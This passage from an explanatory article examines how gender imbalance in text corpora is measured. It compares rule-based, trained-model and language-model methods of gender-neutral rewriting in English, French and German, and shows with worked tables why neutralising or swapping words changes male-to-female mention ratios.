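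However, population and workforce figures are counts of people, while corpus counts are of mentions. If a text mentions each man more often than each woman, as the news articles from 2023 did, its share of female mentions can fall below the share of women in the population, even when the proportion of women among the people it covers matches the population.

### Two groups or three

The figure of 0.25 leaves out half of the mentions in the invented corpus, the 4,000 neutral ones. If they form a group of their own, the shares become 37.5% male, 12.5% female and 50% neutral. Against a reference of one third each, the distance is ½ × (0.042 + 0.208 + 0.167), or about 0.21. The text is the same, but it now seems slightly more balanced. Other texts move much further:

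| Male, female and neutral mentions | Distance with two groups | Distance with three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, 1,000 and 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3,000, 1,000 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 3,000, 1,000 and 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0, 0 and 8,000 | undefined | 0.67 |

When the distance is computed over three groups (male, female and neutral), a text that mentions men three times as often as women can get the same score as one that mentions them equally often. The score combines the balance between men and women with the amount of neutral language, so readers can't separate the two from the score alone.

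The argument for a third group is that two groups ignore a large part of how a text refers to people and leave out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. But a neutral mention is not the same as a mention of a non-binary person. Shieh and colleagues use non-binary characters as their third group and identify them by words such as "they" and "Mx". On neutralised text, a counter like this could count every "they" that had replaced a "he" as a non-binary person.

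It is also hard to say what share of mentions should be neutral. A target of one third is based only on the number of groups, and it lowers the female target from a half to a third, the same problem that splitting categories causes. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* treats an even three-way split as ideal when a model states the gender of an imagined worker as male, female or neither. By that standard, a model that always answered "neither" would be as biased as one that always answered "male". Census tables don't help, because they have no entry for people whose gender a text leaves out. Setting that entry to zero gives the invented corpus a distance of 0.50 from the US population and an infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence (with the observed shares as the first argument).

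Zheng and colleagues faced a similar problem with characters whose race or religion was unclear from the text. They left these characters out of the comparison and reported separately how often a character could be classified. When they gave unclear characters a separate category with a target of zero, their main conclusion held, though two models changed places in the ranking. Reporting two numbers seems the better solution for mentions too. For the invented corpus, these would be the female share of gendered mentions (25%) and the gendered share of all mentions (50%).

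### When no gendered words remain

In a text with no male or female mentions, the male-to-female ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The female share is also undefined, because its denominator, m + f, is zero. The two-group versions of total variation distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence and the representation ratio are undefined too, because they are calculated from shares of the gendered mentions. The gap per million words is zero, its best possible value, while the three-group distance from equal shares is 0.67, its worst.

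Researchers sometimes avoid dividing by zero with Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant, usually one, to each count. Shieh and colleagues used it for names that appeared in only one of two roles. For a text without gendered words, smoothing gives a ratio of 1 ÷ 1, which looks like perfect balance but comes entirely from the added constants. Researchers who report a smoothed ratio should therefore include the raw counts.

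## Rewriting the text in neutral terms

Find-and-replace cannot neutralise English text, because some pronouns have two neutral equivalents and the verbs around them have to change too. Researchers have dealt with this by writing grammatical rules, by training models on the output of those rules and, more recently, by prompting general-purpose language models. All of these methods get most English sentences right, but error rates are several times higher in French and German.

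### The rule-based NeuTral Rewriter

Vanmassenhove and colleagues released their program, the NeuTral Rewriter, in a rule-based version and a neural one. The rule-based version would process this invented sentence in three steps:

> She thinks the boat is his, but the chairman gave it to her.

The program first replaces the pronouns. Most have a single neutral form, such as "they" for "he" and "she", but "her" and "his" have two. "Her" should become "them" in "I gave it to her" but "their" in "her book", and "his" should become "their" in "his book" but "theirs" in "the book is his". The program chooses between them using Stanza, a language-processing toolkit that labels each word's part of speech and identifies which words depend on which. The part-of-speech labels are the same for both uses of "his", so only the dependencies can distinguish them. The sentence is now "They thinks the boat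 is theirs, but the chairman gave it to them."

Next comes an optional noun list, which turns "chairman" into "chairperson". Finally LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, changes "they thinks" to "they think":

> They think the boat is theirs, but the chairperson gave it to them.

Every step has worked, but the meaning has changed. The woman in the original thought the boat belonged to a man, but the people in the rewrite seem to think they own it. The program handles one sentence at a time and treats all pronouns alike, so it cannot use neutral pronouns for one person and keep "he" or "she" for another.

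The noun list has 91 pairs and covers job titles ("fireman" to "firefighter"), feminine forms ("poetess" to "poet") and generic "man" ("man-made" to "human-made"). It does not include kinship words, so "mother" and "brother" are not changed. One entry changes "man and wife" to "husband and wife", which is more even-handed but just as gendered.

Most of the program's mistakes come from the parser or the grammar checker. "He saw her run fast" became "They saw their run fast" because the parser took "her" for a possessive. "He's worked hard" became "They are worked hard", and "He works and works" became "They work and works". The grammar checker also made corrections unrelated to gender, such as changing "Bit pricey" to "A bit pricey".

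Sun and colleagues built a similar program at about the same time. It uses a parser to find verbs whose subject is "he" or "she", and applies its own rules to make those verbs plural. For ambiguous pronouns, it writes every possible version of the sentence and keeps the one to which GPT-2, an early language model, assigns the highest probability. This works less well for "her" than for other pronouns, which is one reason the program makes more mistakes on sentences about women.

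### Models trained on the output of the rules

Parsing every sentence is slow, so both teams used their rules to produce pairs of original and neutral sentences, then trained a neural network to turn the original into the neutral version, much as a translation system would. Vanmassenhove and colleagues used 2.26 million sentences from the discussion site Reddit, and training took about six hours. Sun and colleagues used Wikipedia, and made the two sentences identical in 30% of their pairs so that the model would learn to leave sentences unchanged when they had no gendered words.

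A model trained this way can do better than the rules that produced its training data. Sun and colleagues' rules turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", but their model also changed "dances" to "dance". This is probably because parsing errors are scattered and most training pairs are correct, so the model mainly learns the regular pattern.

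### What the word error rates mean

Both teams measured quality by word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the program's output into a correct rewrite written by a person, divided by the number of words in that rewrite. If the correct rewrite is "They say their boat is old", the output "They says their boat is old" has one wrong word out of six, a rate of 17%. The original sentence, "She says her boat is old", has three wrong words, a rate of 50%.

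Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested their program on 500 film and television subtitles, 500 Reddit sentences and WinoBias+. They made WinoBias+ by adding hand-written neutral versions to WinoBias, a set of 3,167 artificial sentences for testing gender bias in coreference resolution. Sun and colleagues tested theirs on 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news, film quotes and jokes.

| Test sentences | No rewriting | Rules | Trained model |
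|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias+ | 8.76 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Subtitles | 14.09 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Reddit | 11.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Sun and colleagues' set | 12.40 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

The first column matters because most words in a sentence need no change, so a program that did nothing would still get about 90% of the words right. The reduction in the error rate from that starting point is therefore more informative than the final rate. Sun and colleagues' rules reduced the error rate by 95%, and their model by 92%.

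The teams disagree on whether training a model helps. Vanmassenhove and colleagues think their model did better because their rules gave it cleaner examples. But they also trained and partly tested it on Reddit text, whereas Sun and colleagues trained theirs on tidy Wikipedia prose and partly tested it on tweets. Nearly half of the mistakes by Sun and colleagues' model involved spaces, emojis and other rare symbols.

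Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) later checked both teams' reference sentences and rescored the models in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*. The error rate of Vanmassenhove and colleagues' model on Reddit was then 0.75% instead of 0.02%, partly because the new references did not include grammar corrections unrelated to gender. Sun and colleagues' model had an error rate of 0.57% on its own test set. When error rates are this low, differences in convention noticeably affect them. For example, the two teams had chosen different forms, so Amrhein and colleagues had to change "themselves" to "themself" in one team's output before scoring.

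The error rate of half a per cent is per word, so the share of sentences containing an error is higher. The rules made 43 errors in the 500 Reddit sentences. On another set of sentences, discussed below, Sun and colleagues' rules had word error rates of 0.5% to 0.7% and got about one sentence in twenty wrong. At that rate, a corpus with ten million gendered sentences would have about half a million faulty ones.

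The programs' output can have a low error rate and still contain many gendered words, because the people who wrote the reference sentences followed the same conventions as the programs. A "mother" that the program leaves in place is also in the reference, so it does not count as an error.

### Noisy web text

Bartl and Leavy needed to neutralise about 250 million words of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles to train their word representations. The neural version of the NeuTral Rewriter had better test scores than the rule-based version, but on this corpus it often turned email addresses, digits and uncommon words into unintelligible text, so they used the rule-based version.

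The two versions differ because the rules change certain words and mostly leave the rest alone, while the neural version regenerates the whole sentence, including the parts that should stay the same. It can go wrong at any word or symbol that was rare in its training data. Even in Vanmassenhove and colleagues' own test, it replaced two characters it did not know with a placeholder. Their test sentences contained far fewer rare words and symbols than a web crawl does, so the problem barely showed in the scores. A team planning to rewrite a corpus should therefore test the program on a sample of that corpus, including sentences with nothing to neutralise, and count how many of those it changes.

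### A catalogue of 692 word pairs

A list of 91 noun pairs leaves out many gendered words. To find more, Bartl and Leavy searched a 200-million-word sample of OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, in *From Showgirls to Performers* (2024). They looked for singular nouns ending in "-man", "-woman", "-boy", "-girl", "-manship" or "-womanship", and for words beginning with "woman", "girl", "boy" or "man-". They included the hyphen in "man-" to exclude words like "manager" and "mandate".

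They then cleaned the results in three rounds. In the first, they checked the matches by reading them and removed words like "ramen", surnames like "Zimmerman" and misspellings, which left 663 words. In the second, they dropped every word without an entry in BabelNet, a large online dictionary, to exclude slang and sexual terms, which left 417. In the third, they removed remaining false matches such as "boycott" and names from popular culture, and added the masculine form where only the feminine one had appeared. About 350 words remained.

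Each word received one neutral equivalent, which the researchers agreed on by discussion. Sometimes they swapped the ending ("chairman" to "chairperson"). This didn't work for every word ("policeperson" is not a word), so for others they used an existing term ("police officer"), a compound ("crewman" to "crew member"), a synonym ("hitman" to "assassin") or a noun made from the verb ("huntsman" to "hunter"). If a word had a gendered beginning, they removed it ("man-crush" to "crush"). Adding plurals brought the total to 692 pairs.

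The method finds only words with these beginnings and endings, so it misses words such as "mother", "uncle" and "Mrs". The catalogue is much longer than the earlier list but leaves the same kinds of word unchanged. Bartl and Leavy combined the catalogue with the earlier list and used the NeuTral Rewriter for pronouns.

A word list's main weakness is that it gives each word the same replacement in every sentence. Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that this may have produced ungrammatical or nonsensical text. The NeuTral Rewriter's noun list, for example, changes "steward" to "flight attendant", "foreman" to "supervisor" and "freshman" to "first-year student". Applied word by word, it would produce "the union's shop flight attendant", "the supervisor of the jury" and "a first-year student senator". It also changes "heroine" to "hero", so "the heroine marries the hero" would become "the hero marries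 the hero". Longer lists cover more gendered words but also allow more of these mistakes, and a person has to read samples of the output to find them.

### Rewriting by language models

A language model can take context into account and needs no word list, but it may also change other parts of the text. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with Sun and colleagues' rules, using English translations of Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian sentences. They left out the neural NeuTral Rewriter because they could not reproduce its published results. They prompted the model to change all gendered pronouns to singular "they" and nothing else, and included five worked examples in one version of the prompt. The comparison included only sentences without gendered nouns.

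| Translated from | Sentences correct, rules | Sentences correct, GPT-3.5 | Word error rate, rules | Word error rate, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.2% | 98.9% | 0.53% | 0.44% |
| Hungarian | 96.1% | 97.0% | 0.53% | 1.20% |
| Finnish | 95.2% | 96.8% | 0.62% | 1.54% |
| Persian | 94.4% | 97.8% | 0.65% | 1.01% |

When prompted with examples, GPT-3.5 got more sentences right than the rules did for all four languages, but had a higher word error rate for three of them. The rules usually got one word wrong when they failed, while the model often rephrased something unrelated to gender or answered "None", as if the sentence needed no change, which makes every word in it count as an error. The model also changed the tense of "I have never heard of him", giving "I had never heard of them", and merged two people into one by changing "She saw her play baseball" to "They saw themselves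 play baseball". Finnish had the most errors because its sentences were longer and gave the model more to alter. A model might therefore make more unwanted changes when rewriting whole documents than when rewriting single sentences.

A later paper, *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, used a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, to write neutral versions of short artificial sentences about people. The best of several prompts reached 96% accuracy on 100 hand-labelled sentences. Most of its errors were minor cases of over-neutralising, in which the model removed too much. For example, changing "a women's prison" to "a prison" would lose the fact that the prison is for women.

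The 96% is encouraging but probably a little high, because the researchers chose the prompt by its score on the same 100 sentences. With so few sentences, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. Two annotators later checked 200 sentences from the finished dataset, some masculine, some feminine and some neutral. One judged that 95.5% of them matched their gender label, and the other judged that 97% did.

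Language models can also add gender where there was none. In a small test for *ProText* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote passages in a journalistic style, and both introduced "he" or "she" for people whom the original called "they" or did not refer to by pronoun. Their choices followed gender stereotypes, and they tended to use "he" when the noun did not clearly suggest a gender. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) similarly found that models use masculine generics when answering ordinary requests, whether or not the request contains any. Neither test asked for neutral language, so they do not show how often a model adds gender when told to remove it. But they are a good reason not to combine neutralising with other edits, such as summarising or changing the style.

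GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 are well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably make fewer of these mistakes. The same kinds of mistake are still worth checking for, and some checks are easy to automate. For example, a program can compare each rewrite with its original and flag any sentence in which something other than a pronoun, a verb or a gendered noun has changed.

### French collective nouns

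In English, a neutral rewrite usually changes a pronoun, a noun and perhaps a verb. In French, the articles, adjectives and participles that agree with the noun may have to change too. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) replaces plural masculine generics with collective nouns, whose grammatical gender does not depend on who is in the group. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" ("Avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal" ("The avid readership funds the newspaper"), which changes four of the six words.

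Their dictionary lists 315 collective nouns and the member nouns they replace, such as "police" for "policiers" and "armée" for "soldats". More than half are words for the speakers of a language, like "anglophonie", so the dictionary covers fewer kinds of people than its length suggests. A parser finds the words that depend on the replaced noun, and another program changes their endings, getting only about 75% of the words right.

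Doyen and Todirascu compared these rules with two small models trained on the rules' output and with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model. They tested each on 500 sentences. The figures are word error rates in per cent.

| Method | Wikipedia | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Rules | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Trained model (T5) | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Trained model (M2M100) | 6.6 | 4.2 |
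| Claude 3 Opus, without the dictionary | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, with the dictionary | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The rules cut the error rate by about two-thirds, compared with 95% for Sun and colleagues' rules in English. The trained models did worse than the rules and, like the neural NeuTral Rewriter, corrupted rare words and characters. One changed "Zemski" to "Nebski", and the other dropped the "œ" from "main-d'œuvre" ("labour").

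Without the dictionary, Claude 3 Opus's rewrites had a higher error rate on Wikipedia than the untouched text. Some of this is due to the measure, since the model may have chosen an acceptable collective noun that was not in the reference. But it also chose unsuitable ones. In a sentence about a king's debt "to the merchants" of Lübeck, it wrote "au négoce", roughly "to the trade".

Even a correct collective noun can change the meaning. "Soldats" could become "army", "battalion", "infantry" or "regiment", but what some soldiers did is not necessarily what the army did. The method also works only for groups, so it offers no replacement for a noun that refers to a single reader or police officer.

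### German

German writers who want to avoid the masculine generic can use neutral or inclusive forms. For "Berater" ("adviser"), *Building Bridges* (2024) gives the neutral form "Beratende" ("advising person") and the inclusive form "Berater\*in", in which the asterisk stands for all genders. *The Lou Dataset* (2024) also lists longer neutral phrases, such as "ärztliche Fachperson" ("medical professional"). Italian has a similar choice, and *GFG* (2024), a test of Italian rewriting, includes forms with a new neutral ending, such as "lə professorə" for "il professore" or "la professoressa".

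English-style rules fail in German partly because a masculine noun may not refer to a person. "Leiter", for example, can mean "leader" or "ladder". Amrhein and colleagues avoided this problem by creating their training data in reverse. They collected German web sentences that already contained inclusive forms and machine-translated them into English and back. The English translation loses the inclusive marking, and in about 90% of cases the word came back as a masculine generic. They then trained a model to turn these artificial masculine sentences into the real inclusive ones. The model didn't need a rule to recognise words for objects such as ladders, because those words have no inclusive forms.

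On 1,200 sentences from German newspapers, this model reduced the word error rate from 20.6% to 13.2%. An elaborate rule-based program reached 15.0%. It handled masculine words better than the model did, but its error rate on feminine words was 22.2%, higher than if the text had been left unchanged. Amrhein and colleagues also asked 294 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that paragraphs were gender-fair. The originals averaged 1.8, the model's rewrites 2.9 and hand-written rewrites 4.0. About two-thirds of the volunteers disagreed that an error-free masculine text was preferable to a gender-fair one with errors. However, the volunteers came from groups that campaign against gender discrimination, and they were judging text for people to read, not text for training a model.

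These results are for inclusive forms, which make gender more visible. *Adapting Gender-Inclusive Rewriting Models to Gender-Neutral German* (Hauser, 2023) applied the same approach to neutral German and found it harder. Inserting neutral terms from a word list with 2,345 entries gave correct agreement in only 18% of the changed passages. It also replaced ambiguous words in the wrong sense. For example, "Anhänger" can mean "supporter" or "trailer", and text about an online shop where customers could configure their own trailer was rewritten to say that they could configure their own supporters.

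| Method | Grammatical | Fully correct | Gendered passages it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 18% | 10% | 99.6% |
| Genderapp (rules and statistics) | 56% | 42% | 97% |
| Best neural model | 61% | 34% | 54% |

The first two columns are shares of the passages that each method changed. "Fully correct" means grammatical, completely neutral and with the same meaning as before. The last column is biased in favour of the word list and Genderapp, because Hauser used the same list to find the test passages, but the best neural model still missed nearly half of the passages that needed changing. Inclusive endings follow a spelling pattern that a model can apply to words it has never seen, but neutral terms such as "Lehrperson" for "Lehrer" ("teacher") don't. Hauser's models replaced words consistently only if they had seen them at least a thousand times in training.

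### Decisions to record

The same program can produce different texts from the same corpus, depending on what it is set to leave unchanged. Anyone who publishes a rewritten corpus should therefore report these decisions.

The most important choice is whether to rewrite all gendered pronouns or only generic ones. Bartl and Leavy, who rewrote all of them, give the example of a fireman called Zachary, who avoids commitments and whose parents' relationship was full of conflict. The rewrite replaces "he" with "they", so it is unclear whether Zachary or his parents avoid commitments. Rewriting only generic pronouns would prevent this, but a program would first have to work out whether each "he" refers to a particular person, which would introduce coreference errors.

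Papers differ on whether to neutralize references to people whose gender is known. Amrhein and colleagues rewrote these references too, reasoning that the pronouns in a text may be wrong, for example if a translation system guessed them. Rarrick and colleagues instead preserved any gender stated in the Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish or Persian original. Their neutral version of "Her father left her the house in his will" is "Their father left them the house in his will". A program that changes every pronoun would write "in their will", which could suggest that father and child had made one together. Preserving known gender seems the better default for training text meant to teach a model facts about real people, though it leaves more gendered words in the text. Sun and colleagues add that a system should never try to infer a person's pronouns if nobody has stated them.

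Names often suggest a gender even after the pronouns have been made neutral, so a rewriting method has to specify how to treat them. The NeuTral Rewriter leaves them in place. Rarrick and colleagues treated names as unmarked for gender, so "Beyza", usually a woman's name, could go with "her", "his" or "their". A counter that uses a list of names would still count "Beyza" as female.

Quotations record what somebody said, so a program that changes "he" to "they" inside quotation marks misquotes the speaker. Leaving quotations unchanged avoids this, but in news or fiction it could also leave a large share of the gendered words in place.

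Named entities, such as film titles and organisation names, raise the same problem. Bartl and Leavy skipped them when replacing nouns, because otherwise the film *Anchorman* would have become *Anchor*. They did not skip them in the later pronoun step, so a song called "She Loves You" could still become "They Love You".

The exact word list matters, as do the prompt and model version if a language model did the rewriting. Vanmassenhove and colleagues' printed list changes "waitress" to "waiter", but Bartl and Leavy say it changes the word to "server". Some counters may classify "waiter", like "actor", as male, while "server" is clearly neutral.

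## What rewriting does to the counts and why a gap remains

Gender-neutral rewriting removes both male and female mentions, so a text can lose most of its gendered words and still mention men three times as often as women. The ratio changes only if the program's coverage, the share of mentions it replaces, differs between the two genders.

### Coverage and the male-to-female ratio

Suppose a text has m male mentions and f female ones, and a program replaces a share a of the male mentions and a share b of the female ones. It leaves m(1 − a) male mentions and f(1 − b) female ones, so the new ratio is:

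> (m ÷ f) × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)

The ratio of male to female mentions falls only when the share of male mentions replaced (a) is greater than the share of female mentions replaced (b). Replacing a larger number of male mentions is not enough. If a text mentions men more often, a program that replaces equal shares of both will replace more male mentions but leave the ratio unchanged.

The table applies the formula to the invented corpus of one million words, which has 3,000 male, 1,000 female and 4,000 neutral mentions. The gap is male mentions minus female mentions. The last column is the total variation distance between the male, female and neutral shares and an even split of one third each.

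| Male replaced | Female replaced | Male left | Female left | Ratio | Gap | Three-group distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2,000 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 80% | 600 | 200 | 3.0 | 400 | 0.57 |
| 85% | 70% | 450 | 300 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 90% | 600 | 100 | 6.0 | 500 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 97% | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 97% | 99% | 90 | 10 | 9.0 | 80 | 0.65 |

With 80% coverage of both genders, the gap shrinks by 80% and the ratio stays the same. With 80% coverage of one gender and 90% of the other, the gap still shrinks by three quarters, but the ratio doubles. A team that reported only the gap could present either result as a success.

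When a program replaces nearly all gendered words, the ratio of male to female mentions depends on the few it misses. Replacing 99% of male words and 97% of female words leaves equal numbers of each, while swapping those percentages leaves nine male mentions for every female one. Test scores can hide this difference. Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested their program on sentences with balanced numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On a test set like that, the programs in the last two rows would get the same score, because both would replace 98% of the gendered words.

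The three-group distance rises in every row because each replaced word joins the neutral group, which already held half of all mentions. In a text that started with no neutral mentions, the distance would first fall and then rise as more words were replaced. Replacing a third of the male and female mentions would lower it from 0.42 to 0.17, and replacing 80% would raise it to 0.47. The ratio between male and female mentions would stay at 3:1 throughout.

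To turn a 3:1 ratio of male to female mentions into parity, a program would have to keep three times as large a share of the female mentions as of the male ones. For example, it could replace 80% of the male mentions and 40% of the female ones. The resulting text would be odd, because most men would be "they" while most women would still be "she".

### A recount of 50 million words

Very few papers count mentions both before and after neutral rewriting. The clearest case is *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025), which compares the original and neutralised versions of Small Heap. This collection contains 50 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. Bartl and Leavy compiled it and neutralised it with their noun lists and the NeuTral Rewriter.

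The counter used 142 pairs of male and female words, including pronouns, kinship words and titles of address. In the original text it found 592,243 male mentions and 235,461 female ones, a ratio of 2.5. The total variation distance from equal shares was 0.216 in the original text and 0.145 in the neutralised version.

Görge and colleagues show the remaining counts only as bars in a chart, but the distance gives the ratio. A distance of 0.145 means that 64.5% of the remaining mentions were male, or 1.8 male mentions for each female one. The formula then gives (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b) as about 0.72. If the program left 20% of the female mentions in place, for instance, it left about 14% of the male ones. It would have had to leave only 8% to reach parity.

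The rewriting reduced the imbalance by about a third on this measure, but men still had a clear majority of the remaining mentions. Two features of the word list probably make the remaining imbalance look somewhat larger than it is. The male list includes "hero", so the NeuTral Rewriter adds a male mention each time it changes "heroine" to "hero". The list also includes "god" and "prior" (the head of a monastery, paired with "prioress"). Unless the program checks how a word is used, "prior to the meeting" counts as a male mention that no neutral rewriter would change. Such words make up a larger share of the mentions once the hundreds of thousands of pronouns are gone.

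Leaving out names may have the opposite effect. Görge and colleagues excluded them because some, such as Jordan, are ambiguous. If the names in Small Heap are mostly men's, counting them would show that more of the imbalance remains after rewriting.

### Equal treatment, unequal coverage

The program had no instruction to replace more male words than female ones. The difference probably arises because texts refer to men and women with different mixtures of words, and the program covers some kinds of word much better than others.

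Pronouns are common and mostly masculine. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) reports that 79.1% of third-person pronouns in a one-million-token Dutch corpus are masculine. Kinship words are split much more evenly. The noun counter for 55 languages, whose list is largely family words, counted more feminine than masculine nouns in its English Wikipedia sentences. A program that replaces pronouns but not kinship words will therefore tend to replace a larger share of male mentions than of female ones.

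This table divides the 3,000 male and 1,000 female mentions in the invented corpus by kind of word. The program replaces 95% of pronouns and job titles for both genders and leaves all other words unchanged.

| Kind of word | Male before | Female before | Male left | Female left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 2,000 | 600 | 100 | 30 |
| Job titles | 200 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Kinship words | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
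| Titles of address | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| First names | 500 | 120 | 500 | 120 |
| All | 3,000 | 1,000 | 910 | 392 |

The program treats male and female mentions the same way within each kind of word. But overall it replaces 70% of male mentions and 61% of female ones, which lowers the ratio of male to female mentions from 3.0 to 2.3. Most of the remaining mentions are words the program never tries to replace, so the final ratio depends largely on how many of those are male and how many are female.

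Adding more words to the program's list can therefore make the ratio worse. If the program also neutralized all kinship words, such as by changing "mother" and "father" to "parent", 710 male mentions and 192 female ones would remain. The ratio would be 3.7, higher than before any rewriting. In general, removing a group of words lowers the ratio only if the group has a higher ratio of male to female mentions than the rest of the text.

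The apparent result also depends on whether the counter includes first names. For the program in the table, the figure would fall from 3.0 to 2.3 with names included and from 2.8 to 1.5 without them. In *Transcending the "Male Code"*, Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023) looked for masculine bias separately in pronouns, gender-marked words and names in two sets of text for training virtual assistants. A recount of rewritten text could use the same three categories to show where the remaining imbalance comes from.

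### Job titles

Style guides have paid a lot of attention to words like "spokesman", and neutralising these words removes more male mentions than female ones. Bartl and Leavy counted gendered nouns in the 200 million tokens of web pages they used to build their catalogue.

| Masculine form | Count | Feminine form | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spokesman | 44,004 | spokeswoman | 14,044 | 3.1 |
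| congressman | 4,551 | congresswoman | 419 | 10.9 |
| businessman | 3,830 | businesswoman | 231 | 16.6 |
| policeman | 3,015 | policewoman | 151 | 20.0 |
| Ten most frequent in "-man" | 60,103 | Ten most frequent in "-woman" | 15,004 | 4.0 |

Words ending in "-boy" and "-girl" are rarer and even less balanced, with 1,167 cowboys and 39 cowgirls.

The "-man" and "-woman" words in the top ten lists have a male-to-female ratio of 4.0, compared with 2.5 for all gendered mentions in Small Heap, so removing them should lower the overall ratio. But the effect would be small because there are so few of them. At the same frequency, Small Heap would contain about 15,000 of the "-man" words and 3,750 of the "-woman" words, roughly 2% of its gendered mentions. Removing them all would reduce the distance from equal shares from 0.216 to 0.214.

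This estimate is rough because the counts cover only singular forms and Small Heap is only half web pages. Even if there were twice as many of these words, removing them would lower the distance only to 0.212. Görge and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they lengthened their word lists one pair at a time, starting with the most frequent words. After about 30 pairs, each further pair changed the distance by less than 0.00001.

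Most of the fall from 0.216 to 0.145 must therefore have come from pronouns. Neutralising job titles is still worthwhile, because "congressman" can be a masculine generic and can reinforce the idea that the job belongs to men. But it will hardly affect a measure of how often a text mentions men and women.

### Words that escape the rewriter

Names, kinship words and titles of address usually remain because the designers chose to keep them. Other gendered words remain by accident or as a side effect of another rule.

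A program that rewrites text from a word list leaves any word not on the list unchanged, including misspellings. Bartl and Leavy found "camerman" and "sopkesman" in their corpus and left them out of the catalogue. Their dictionary check then removed 23 of 47 words ending in "-girl" but only 33 of 271 ending in "-man", so the catalogue covers a smaller proportion of the female words than of the male ones. The missing words are probably too rare to affect the total much.

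Image captions have the same problem. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) worked with COCO, a set of photographs with five captions each. Using a word list, they found 30,541 training images whose captions had male words but no female ones, and 11,781 with the reverse, a ratio of 2.6. They then neutralised captions by replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with "person". They acknowledge that the list used for labelling misses misspelled and rarer gendered words. If the replacement list lacks the same words, those words will stay in the neutral captions.

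Rules that protect named entities or quotations also lower coverage. In news, how protected quotations affect the ratio would depend on whom the quoted speakers were talking about. A team that rewrote only sentences about one person, as Sun and colleagues did, would leave sentences such as "He told her that she was late" unchanged.

Many rewriting errors leave no gap in coverage because they still remove the gendered word. "They saw their run fast" is a bad rewrite of "He saw her run fast", but both pronouns are neutral. An error leaves a gap only when the program keeps a gendered word or inserts a new one. Word error rate counts errors that leave a gap together with those that don't, so a and b in the formula can't be calculated from it. To find them, a team needs to count the male and female words remaining in the output and divide each count by the corresponding count in the original text.

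### Reaching parity by swapping

Gender swapping can balance a text without depending on unequal coverage. The simplest method adds a swapped copy of every sentence that contains a gendered word. If the original has m male mentions and f female ones, the copy has the reverse, so together they have m + f of each. For the invented corpus, that is 4,000 male mentions and 4,000 female ones.

The drawback of this method is that it makes the text longer. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) applied it to a small language-model training corpus, which grew by about 59%. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) did the same for Maltese, using a gendered word list, and reports changing 17.4% of sentences to the opposite gender.

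This balance holds only for the words the program swaps. If it left the 500 male and 120 female first names in the invented corpus unchanged, and every mention was in a copied sentence, the final text would have 4,380 male and 3,620 female mentions. The ratio of male to female mentions would be 1.2, close to parity, but it would be exactly 1 if the counter ignored names.

*The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2021) reports counts from a real set of rewritten sentences. Linguists labeled Arabic sentences from film and television subtitles with the gender, if any, that each marked for the speaker and for the listener. Arabic marks gender on verbs, nouns and adjectives, so even "I'm so happy for you" can show whether a man or a woman is speaking. The linguists then rewrote each gendered sentence for the other gender, and software compared the versions to identify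 the gendered words. About 97% of the changes used a different form of the same word, and the rest needed a new word, such as "sister" for "brother".

A year later, in *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (2022), Alhafni, Habash and colleagues prepared 5,000 more sentences in the same way, as a test set for a competition.

| Text | Masculine words before | Feminine words before | Ratio before | Words of each gender after |
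|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 corpus | 19,241 | 8,355 | 2.3 | 29,033 |
| 2022 test set | 2,046 | 876 | 2.3 | 3,076 |

The final counts are slightly higher than m + f because a sentence that marked the gender of both speaker and listener received three new versions, one for each remaining combination of genders. The corpus grew from 58,035 sentences to 80,326.

The parity is exact, but it covers only words for the speaker and the listener. Alhafni and colleagues did not label words for third parties, and they told the linguists to treat all names as ambiguous, even those with a strong gender association. They also arranged the sentences into one version with all the labelled words masculine and another with all of them feminine. Swapping can therefore produce any chosen share of male and female mentions, whereas the share after neutral rewriting depends on which words the rewriting covers.

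Swapping in place avoids the extra text. Each swap removes a male mention and adds a female one, so 1,000 swaps would balance the invented corpus, whereas neutralising only male mentions would take 2,000 replacements. Görge and colleagues tried two versions of in-place swapping on Small Heap, which allows a comparison with neutral rewriting of the same text.

| Method | Distance from equal shares | Male-to-female ratio |
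|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.216 | 2.5 |
| Neutral rewriting | 0.145 | 1.8 |
| Simple swapping | 0.121 | 1.6 |
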